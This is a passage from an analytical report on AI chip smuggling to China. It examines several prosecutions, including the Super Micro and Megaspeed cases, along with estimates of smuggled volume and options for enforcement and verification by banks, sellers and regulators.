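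Janford's bank had fewer warning signs. Chinese buyers do purchase houses in Florida, so a company called Janford Realtor could receive money from China without looking strange. If the nine wires made up the whole $3.89 million, they averaged about $430,000, roughly the price of a house. Any payment from Janford to an electronics company would have been more suspicious, because a property business does not need AI chips. The Chinese companies also allegedly paid Raymond's company directly, and those transfers would have looked like ordinary payments to an electronics seller.

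Earthmade's business matched its payments best. Kovar (2026) found in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that the company's website offered Super Micro servers and several Nvidia products. So the bank would have seen a computer dealer receiving money from Malaysia and buying computers, with no payments from China. Kovar phoned the company and reached a recorded greeting that gave the name Greg, which suggests a small operation. An average of $17.6 million a month is a lot for such a dealer, though many honest AI server sellers were also growing very fast in 2024.

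If the payers really were shipping companies, their line of business may have been the best clue in Earthmade's account. A bank could have asked why a shipper was paying for the servers it carried and who would use them. The answer could be innocent, since freight companies sometimes pay on a customer's behalf, but an innocent customer could name the final buyer.

Banks' usual checks on the source of funds would have helped much less, because buyers of smuggled chips may pay with lawful earnings. A large Chinese technology company, for example, can show that it earned its money from advertising or online shopping, and a bank that confirmed this could still miss the illegal purchase.

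These warning signs also fit many honest importers, so a bank would have to narrow its search. It could, for example, look for accounts that receive large foreign payments and soon afterwards pay a seller of AI chips or servers. Hao Global would match this pattern, and Janford might. Earthmade would match too, but it could explain its purchases by pointing to its website. Banks would need an up-to-date list of AI chip and server sellers, which Nvidia and the server makers could help compile.

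### Did a bank report start any of the cases?

Neither the Justice Department's announcements nor the press coverage credits a bank with starting any of the three investigations. In the Janford case, the department thanks Homeland Security Investigations, BIS and a Defense Department criminal investigation service. In the Earthmade case, an FBI official thanks partners in the "private sector" without naming them. They could include a bank, but a server maker or freight company is just as likely.

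This omission is weak evidence either way, because suspicious activity reports are confidential. Investigators may use one as a lead and then subpoena the same account records, in which case the indictment would mention only the transfers.

Bank records were useful once investigators had them. Prosecutors could give dates and amounts for Janford's wires and show that Hsu's money came from people tied to China. It is much harder to prove where a server ended up after it left a warehouse in Malaysia. But the records seem to have helped more in establishing who paid for the chips than in stopping their delivery. Hsu's chips were still moving in May 2025, about seven months after the scheme began, and Lui was arrested nearly two years after the last payments in the reported indictment.

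### What money-laundering charges add

Prosecutors charged all four Janford defendants and Lui with conspiracy to launder money, and Ho and Raymond with laundering itself. Under federal law, sending money into or out of the United States to promote certain crimes, including smuggling goods out of the country, is money laundering even if the money is clean. Nobody has alleged that the Chinese buyers earned their money from crime.

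The most obvious effect is that each transfer can become a separate offence. Ho faces nine laundering counts, and the indictment lists nine wires. The maximum sentences for all his charges, served consecutively, would total 330 years, including 200 for laundering and laundering conspiracy. Real sentences are far shorter, but the extra charges give a defendant a stronger reason to plead guilty and cooperate.

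Money laundering charges also help prosecutors reach people who handled only part of the scheme. Raymond faces two counts of illegal export but seven of money laundering. Someone who never touched a chip but lent a bank account or arranged transfers could also be charged with laundering if prosecutors could show they knew what the money was for. A conviction lets the government take the money involved in the transfers, not just the profit, which matters when a middleman keeps a small commission and passes on the rest.

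Laundering charges can also help abroad. Many countries extradite people only for acts that are also crimes under their own law. Breaking an American licence rule may not qualify, but fraud and money laundering are crimes almost everywhere. In Singapore, for example, prosecutors have accused Alan Wei Zhaolun, an executive at Aperia Group, of money laundering in a fraud case about servers with Nvidia chips. He and three others allegedly misrepresented themselves to obtain the servers and then rerouted them to China (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). He pleaded not guilty. The case rests on the alleged deception of the seller, so it does not require Singapore to enforce US export controls.

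These charges make punishment more likely, but not sooner. Lui allegedly ordered the 27 servers in January 2024, and the grand jury indicted him 32 months later, in September 2026. A developer could have completed about ten 90-day training runs in that time. A long sentence may deter future middlemen, but it has little effect on a developer in China whom American agents cannot arrest.

Hsu's case also shows that prosecutors can pursue chip smugglers without laundering charges. He pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the Justice Department, and the wire transfers served as evidence of who had funded him. A laundering charge also depends on another crime that the laundering laws list. If Congress limited domestic training runs, it would have to add violations to that list before prosecutors could use the laundering laws against people who paid for illegal runs.

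### What the sellers could have checked

A basic identity check would probably have cleared all three companies. They were real companies, and prosecutors describe Ho, Li, Hsu and Lui as their owners. A check under the banks' 25% ownership rule would have identified the right owners in each case and found no Chinese parent company. The companies hid who their customers were, which an ownership check is not designed to reveal.

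Comparing the order with the buyer's business would have caught more. A supplier that searched online for "Janford Realtor" should have wondered why an estate agent wanted 400 A100s. Hao Global had a fake address, according to Covering Katy, so a visit or a map might have exposed it. Checking its accounts would have shown that it could not pay for $160 million worth of chips with its own money, though Earthmade would have passed both checks.

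But a check on a buyer only works if the seller wants to know the answer. If the charges against Raymond are true, he was part of the scheme while supplying Janford, and no form he asked Janford to fill in would have stopped it. Only a company further up the supply chain could have caught it, by asking Raymond who his customers were and contacting some of them. A sale inside the United States usually needs no licence, so that company had little legal reason to ask.

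Nvidia reports better results from its own checks. In spring 2026, prosecutors charged three other people with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Thailand. The US Department of Justice says they began planning in May 2023 and wanted to get the servers from a hardware company in California. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement covers only its own sales, while a buyer it rejects can still try a reseller.

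For Earthmade, the manufacturer would have had to contact the end user that Lui named. Calling a number that Lui supplied would not have been enough, because a partner could have answered. The manufacturer could have looked up the company independently and asked to see the planned server room and its power supply. A $5,000 trip to Malaysia would have cost less than 0.1% of the $7.6 million order.

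Even a visit could have come too early to catch the diversion. The 27 servers were part of an order placed in January and had reportedly gone on to China by March, so an inspector who arrived in between might have found all of them in Malaysia. The manufacturer would have had to check again later, for example by asking for proof of location whenever the buyer wanted repairs or software updates. Repeat checks would cost more and annoy honest customers, but they would test whether the servers had stayed where the buyer promised to keep them.

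## The Super Micro case and how much smuggling is caught

Earthmade's suppliers might have caught the diversion by checking on the servers after delivery. Super Micro, a server maker in California, did check on servers it had sold to a large customer in Southeast Asia, and so did US officials. Prosecutors say the people behind the orders had fake servers ready for both inspections.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

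### A real company with $2.5 billion of orders

The buyer was a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites press reports that it was OBON, a Bangkok firm. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told Company-1's executives what to order, and false documents then presented the company as the end user. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to its own site in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

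Prosecutors gave a dollar value for only part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China. Epoch AI estimates that the whole $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. If they all ran together, these chips could finish the 10^26 FLOP example run in about three weeks, but the brokers had more than one customer in China.

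### How the checks failed

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

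In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December, and surveillance cameras recorded the pair at work. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

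If each server held eight chips, Company-1 bought about 10,000 servers over the two years, and the team counted about a fifth of them in August. Even if all of those had been real, somebody still needed to find the others, which may have been at another site or not yet delivered.

A check on electricity would have been harder to evade. Grunewald writes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The country's data centre owners would know about a customer that large. Super Micro could have asked them instead of relying on leases the buyer provided.

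An identity check would have found much less. Company-1 existed, rented warehouses and could pay its bills. The published allegations concern where the servers went and do not dispute who owned the company. According to the indictment, the payments passed through banks in New York, but those banks would have seen an Asian company paying a well-known American server maker. They might have asked about the amounts, but the false documents could have explained them.

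Some people at Super Micro also had reasons not to check closely where servers went. Liaw's job was to bring in business, and a server counted as a sale wherever it ended up. If the charges are true, compliance staff could stop a shipment, but a more powerful colleague could get it moving again. TD Bank's executives also put growth ahead of compliance.

The law gives sellers only a weak incentive to investigate their customers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can fine a company for a violation it did not know about, but is reportedly reluctant to. A seller that investigates a customer and finds a problem has to give up a sale it could usually have kept by doing the minimum.

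### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to November 12 and reports that he must give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York and faces sentencing in September 2027.

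Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Sun's plea does not prove the case against either of them, though his testimony could help prosecutors.

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Super Micro says the three men deceived it. It cut ties with them, Liaw left the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the company's wider export compliance. Gerut (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had earlier trouble with export controls, in a matter concerning Iran.

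In Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reports. At eight chips per server, that is about 590 chips, so the case is far smaller than the American one. But Taiwanese prosecutors, unlike American agents, can arrest people and search buildings in Taiwan.

### Estimating what nobody sees

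No customs office counts smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases they know about. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Epoch AI says their model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI used much the same inputs for its own estimate, with 38 to 150 sellers each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each gives a total of 120,000.

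Because both inputs are so uncertain, the answer could be anywhere from 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and two sellers may advertise the same chips. But a company that arranges its own smuggling doesn't need to advertise, so its chips would not appear in the listings.

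Two newer estimates also cover 2025. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure forward. Epoch AI combined two methods. For the first, it listed public allegations about diverted chips, discounted them for error and then scaled them up to account for unnoticed smuggling. For the second, it estimated sales inside China roughly as CNAS had.

| Estimate (90% range in brackets) | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Computing power over both years, in H100s |
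|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three results are close, but they support each other less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions about sellers would affect all three.

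Trade statistics offer a more independent test. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the server trade that China and Malaysia reported for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to hide the destination when the servers leave Malaysia but not when they arrive in China, where selling the chips is legal. The figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port. If the $3.2 billion gap is all smuggled servers, it amounts to about 100,000 chips at the average price in the Super Micro case, and Malaysia is only one of the smuggling routes.

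*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS study, gives evidence that chip smuggling has continued, but does not estimate the total. It uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes by which restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities.

### What share is caught

Epoch AI's estimate doesn't measure how much smuggling investigators detect, because the detection rate is one of its assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities uncover between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If known cases account for 100,000 chips that really reached China, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

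Cases involving two companies also account for roughly 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, which totals about 282,000 H100s' worth. The companies are Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies smuggling. The total would change considerably if another large case emerged or if the allegations against either company turned out to be unfounded. Grunewald cites a later allegation about a former Megaspeed executive that concerns around 240,000 chips. That is more than the number of chips on Epoch AI's whole list, though the two probably overlap.

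The sums in the Janford, Hao Global, Earthmade and Super Micro cases total about $974 million if the Super Micro case counts for $510 million, and about $3 billion if it counts for the full $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for the two years is 466,000 chips, which would have cost more than $14 billion at $31,000 each, the average in the Super Micro case. American prosecutors may therefore have charged people over somewhere between 7% and 20% of the trade. This comparison is rough, since some of the chips in these cases never reached China and some of the charges may fail.

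Most of these charges came after the chips had gone. In Operation Gatekeeper, agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, about 0.3% of that $14 billion. Agents have stopped other shipments too, but the share they intercept is probably closer to the tiny fraction of laundered money that governments seize than to the share of smuggling that is eventually detected. Epoch AI notes that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat smuggler once can expose years of earlier deals.

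Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips amounts to roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Grunewald puts smuggled and remotely rented chips together at almost half. The smuggled chips could supply about 20 training runs like the 10^26 FLOP example at the same time, if they were gathered into large enough clusters. Many buyers get only a few hundred at once, so no single developer has close to the total, but 5% of these chips would be enough for one such run.

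### Six officers for half of Asia

BIS has few people to find smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist report that its whole budget in 2025 was $191 million, only part of which was for enforcement. Company-1 allegedly diverted goods worth more than two and a half times that whole budget in a few weeks. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though BIS had taken on the Russia and chip controls since 2022. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS's 2026 budget.

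In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and in May 2024 it reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit its investigations inside China. An officer can visit a warehouse in Thailand but usually cannot follow the servers to their final destination.

More officers would help, but inspections can still fail, as the replicas allegedly prepared for the December visit show. Grunewald and Fist therefore also recommend getting more information from sellers and whistleblowers. BIS could require sellers to notify it whenever controlled chips are exported or change owners, which would have shown it how many servers Company-1 was accumulating. Congress could also reward people who report violations. A similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission has helped collect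 between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Such a programme would give compliance staff somewhere else to take their suspicions if sales executives can override them.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has changed its position on smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that its AI chips were being diverted. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this the first time he acknowledged that smugglers had sent the company's advanced chips to China.

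In written testimony, Huang (2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. He also argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, set up a board committee on export controls and introduced tracking technology called Fleet Intelligence.

Huang's assurance depends on what Nvidia believed, so it would still be true even if the company had missed obvious warnings. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Huang could not or would not give the number of diverted chips. He sees a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. However, server makers choose their own customers, so Nvidia may know only what they tell it.

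### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to build location checks into controlled chips. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In one method of checking, a computer at a known address sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Bangkok gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A non-working replica could not answer. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports growing interest in such checks among US policymakers, and Grunewald and Fist argue that BIS could already demand them as a condition of export licences.

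Location checks would not recover chips already in China, and a smuggler could disconnect a chip so that it never responds. But if 10,000 servers failed to respond, Nvidia or BIS would know within days, not months, to investigate and to stop the next delivery. The checks would also do nothing about a server that stays in its declared data centre in Malaysia while a developer in Beijing uses it over a network.

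## Megaspeed: a cloud company under investigation

US investigators suspect that Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies this. It also rented out chips in Southeast Asia, and one of its main customers was a subsidiary of the Chinese internet group Alibaba. Chip sellers had to vet Megaspeed as a buyer, but the company itself was best placed to check who used the chips. As of early December 2026, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia are public.

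### From a games company to Nvidia's biggest buyer in the region

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. That November, ownership passed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company.

The original 7Road was a Chinese games company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Thairath Online reports that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, controlled Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, and that Swiftdata belonged to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. The register lists Tan as the sole director of both Swiftdata and Megaspeed.

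The sale to Swiftdata came in the same month as the headquarters test, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent. A Singaporean owner would keep Megaspeed outside that test if he really ran it from Singapore. The timing is suspicious but does not prove why the sale took place.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 136,000 chips, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. That is over four times as many chips as the example training run needs, and more than half were Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes Megaspeed as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

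On December 1, 2026, Reuters published details of 110 internal records from 2024 and 2025, totalling about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists them. The total mixes purchases with deposits, loans and amendments, and counts some deals more than once, so it cannot be compared with the $4.6 billion of imports. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the licences that some deals may have needed.

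Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded orders totalling about $1.6 billion for about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips. At eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 52,000 chips. Many of the largest orders went to Aivres, the Inspur-linked server maker in California. In May 2025 Megaspeed also recorded a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of data centre capacity with YTL DC South in Malaysia. Other entries concern sites in Thailand and Indonesia.

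Megaspeed's internal records do not show any hardware reaching China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. But she also reports that The New York Times separately traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies tied to Alice Huang. Those servers would be direct evidence of smuggling if they were in China and came from Megaspeed's purchases.

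### Who paid for the chips

The deposits in the records are the best clue to Megaspeed's funding. In March 2025 it recorded refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing units and $1.52 billion for 440 more. The customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, which was to rent the units until March 2028.

Both deposits were about $3.45 million per unit. Four months later, Megaspeed recorded an order for units with Nvidia's GB300 chips at $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with extra components. The units may not be the same model, but Apex's deposits seem to have been large enough to pay for most or all of the hardware. The usual advance on a cloud contract is 25%, so the deposits look more like a customer financing its supplier's purchases than an ordinary advance.

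Two other entries suggest the same thing. Megaspeed recorded a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules, and it ordered the same number of servers with H200s for $547 million, probably for Alibaba's use. None of this proves that the money moved, though Liang also reports a financial arrangement between Apex and Speedmatrix.

Another agreement with Apex, for $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The added capacity equals about 45,000 H100s if the contract measures speed as in the earlier H100 example, or fewer if it uses the higher speeds that chips reach on less precise numbers. Either way, this one customer was renting enough to train large models.

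### What the two governments have confirmed

Most of the dates come from the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) and the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations | US statement |
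| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs began to investigate possible false declarations about server purchases | Singapore statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US statement |
| June 24, 2025 | BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Alice Huang present, and Singapore's police interviewed her | Singapore statement |
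| After the inspection | The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation | US statement |
| August 30, 2025 | Alice Huang left Megaspeed | Company statement |
| February 2026 | Singapore's police found too little evidence that she had committed a declaration offence, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information and barred her from returning | Singapore statement |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List | BIS rule |

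The joint statement does not specify the number of chips. The Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began.

Megaspeed says it takes its export duties "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with US authorities, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Nvidia says its policy is to comply with the rules. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and plans to contest the listing.

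Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that Nvidia has now received a subpoena but is not the focus of the investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche says prosecutors have found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive. The summary also reports that the FBI is separately investigating whether Alice Huang broke laws on foreign agents.

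The two governments also worked separately for months. Singapore learned of US interest in Megaspeed only at the June 2025 inspection, although Commerce had opened its case the year before. Singapore's police wanted to know whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere, so they needed information from the countries at both ends of the route. Since July 2025, the police have repeatedly asked US authorities for help getting information from Super Micro, and say they have received little.

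Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police were looking for false statements. Their case would not have covered a buyer who lacked an American licence but told the truth.

### Whether politics slowed the case

On November 9, 2026, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had stopped its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the agents running it. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Teter emailed the agents in August 2025 and wrote that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who reportedly told them to continue to follow the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials still thought the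 contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

A Commerce official denied that Kessler had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in their work (黃 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). The joint statement presents the Justice Department's lead role as the next step after the inspection.

Both accounts could be partly true. Commerce normally refers possible crimes to prosecutors, and Kessler's reported reply was proper. But Nvidia's lawyer invoked the agents' superior while they were examining Nvidia's sales, which could make an agent more cautious even if nobody gave an improper order.

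The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to explain. The Financial Times reported that Commerce had put off the listing (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not restrict other sellers until 17 months later. Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the inspection, so BIS was probably not delaying to avoid alerting it, as investigators sometimes do. BIS may have wanted to protect the trade truce with China, or it may have lacked evidence. It announced the listing two weeks after the Financial Times report, so publicity may have sped up the decision.

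Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO amid ongoing investigations* (2026) reports that Congress is also investigating.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's leader on November 12 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and the board reinstated him on November 23 (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). President Trump had called for his return the day before, citing the attorney general's assurance that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation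 into export controls. Trump may be right about Huang, but prosecutors who later found evidence against Nvidia's management would have to contradict both the president and the attorney general, their own superior.

### What a seller could have found out

An ordinary ownership check would probably have ended with Tan. Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, according to Liang, so a seller who checked the register in 2024 would not have found her there. But the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs says she was chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers when the police investigated her in 2025.

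The police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. A seller that sent Megaspeed a questionnaire had little reason to expect more accurate answers. However, anyone at Nvidia or Aivres who negotiated with her could have noticed that she ran the company but was not listed as a director.

Other warning signs were easy to find. The Straits Times reported in October 2025 that most of Tan's earlier businesses had closed and that Megaspeed's office showed no sign of activity. A relative believed Tan lived in China. When the newspaper visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, it found an interior design firm. Aaron Bartnick, a former Biden administration official, told The New York Times that Megaspeed raised "many red flags", including its claims about ownership (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*).

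These signs should have made a seller ask where Megaspeed's real headquarters was. The seller could not have answered that question from the signs alone, because a Singaporean can own a company and sign its contracts while taking instructions from someone in China without the seller knowing.

Finding out who paid would have been easier. A seller could have asked how a company that had existed in its current form for two years could afford $4.6 billion of hardware, and demanded the customer contracts that funded the purchase. If Megaspeed had handed over its agreement with Apex, the seller would have known that much of the money was Alibaba's. But Apex was not on the Entity List until November 2026, so the seller could still have gone ahead with the sale.

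Aivres, which has its own links to Inspur, had little reason to avoid a Chinese customer. Nvidia had more to lose, but it cut Megaspeed off only after Commerce had asked for its sales records. In July 2025, the month after Nvidia's decision, Speedmatrix still recorded an $804 million order with Aivres for 249 GB300 units. If Aivres delivered them, Nvidia's "no sell" list did not stop one of its highest-ranked partners from making the sale. Otherwise, Nvidia's refusal may have been more effective than the order suggests.

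A seller could also have compared the number of chips Megaspeed imported with the power available at its data centres. Bloomberg found fewer chips in the company's known data centres than it had imported, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If 80,000 chips need more than 100 megawatts, as in the Super Micro case, 136,000 chips need more than 170. The YTL agreement covered 96 megawatts, and Megaspeed's proposed deal for another 100 was for delivery in 2026. The missing chips might have been at other Megaspeed sites, or in a warehouse while builders finished the data centres. A seller could have found out by refusing each new delivery until it had seen the chips from the previous one running.

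### What lenders and investors could see

A lender to a cloud company has good reason to learn more about it than a seller does. The chips are often collateral for the loan, so the lender needs to know how many there are, where they are and which customers will pay for them. Megaspeed's agreement with YTL DC South required a $300 million bank guarantee, under which a bank would have to pay the landlord if Megaspeed did not. Any bank that issued the guarantee should have examined Megaspeed's contracts closely.

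But a bank might have been reassured by what it found, because a three-year contract with Alibaba, backed by deposits about as large as the hardware bill, makes a young company a much safer borrower. An export investigator would treat the same contract as a reason to investigate further. Banks also had limited influence over Megaspeed, since the two Apex deposits were about 12 times as large as the guarantee, and a cloud company whose customer pays for the chips in advance doesn't need most lenders.

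Lenders have a financial reason to care about export rules. Liang notes that companies on the Entity List, which now includes Megaspeed, may struggle to get spare parts from the US. Servers the owner cannot repair or replace are poor collateral. A lender could protect itself by requiring regular proof of where the chips are and a right to inspect them. These terms would also help BIS, whose June 2025 inspection was voluntary.

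Shareholders could see much less, because Megaspeed is private and Nvidia's sales to it went largely through Aivres. An investor reading Nvidia's accounts would not necessarily have noticed how much Megaspeed was buying. Bot Mutiny reports that one Nvidia shareholder has sued over statements connected with Megaspeed, though the allegations are untested. Commerce first became suspicious of Megaspeed through its own monitoring for chip diversion, but some of what journalists later reported came from company registers and customs data, which a large investor could also have checked.

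### If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia

According to Cryptopolitan, the US investigation centres on two possible violations: that Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence, and that it was a Chinese company in practice despite its Singapore registration. These do not include renting chips to Alibaba.

| If the facts were | Did anyone need a US licence at the time? |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed was independent of China, and Apex rented chips in Malaysia | Probably not |
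| Megaspeed had its real headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and the chips stayed in Malaysia | Yes, the exporter did |
| Megaspeed was independent but sent the chips on to China | Yes, Megaspeed did |

BIS did not treat renting computing as an export at the time, so on the first set of facts Alibaba could lawfully use chips that nobody could legally have shipped to it in China. Apex did not need to hide its name from Megaspeed, and an identity check would have confirmed a lawful customer. Exceptions covered uses such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, but no public evidence shows that Apex's rentals supported either. BIS did not restrict such rentals until November 2026, and its claim then about the legality of earlier ones is open to challenge.

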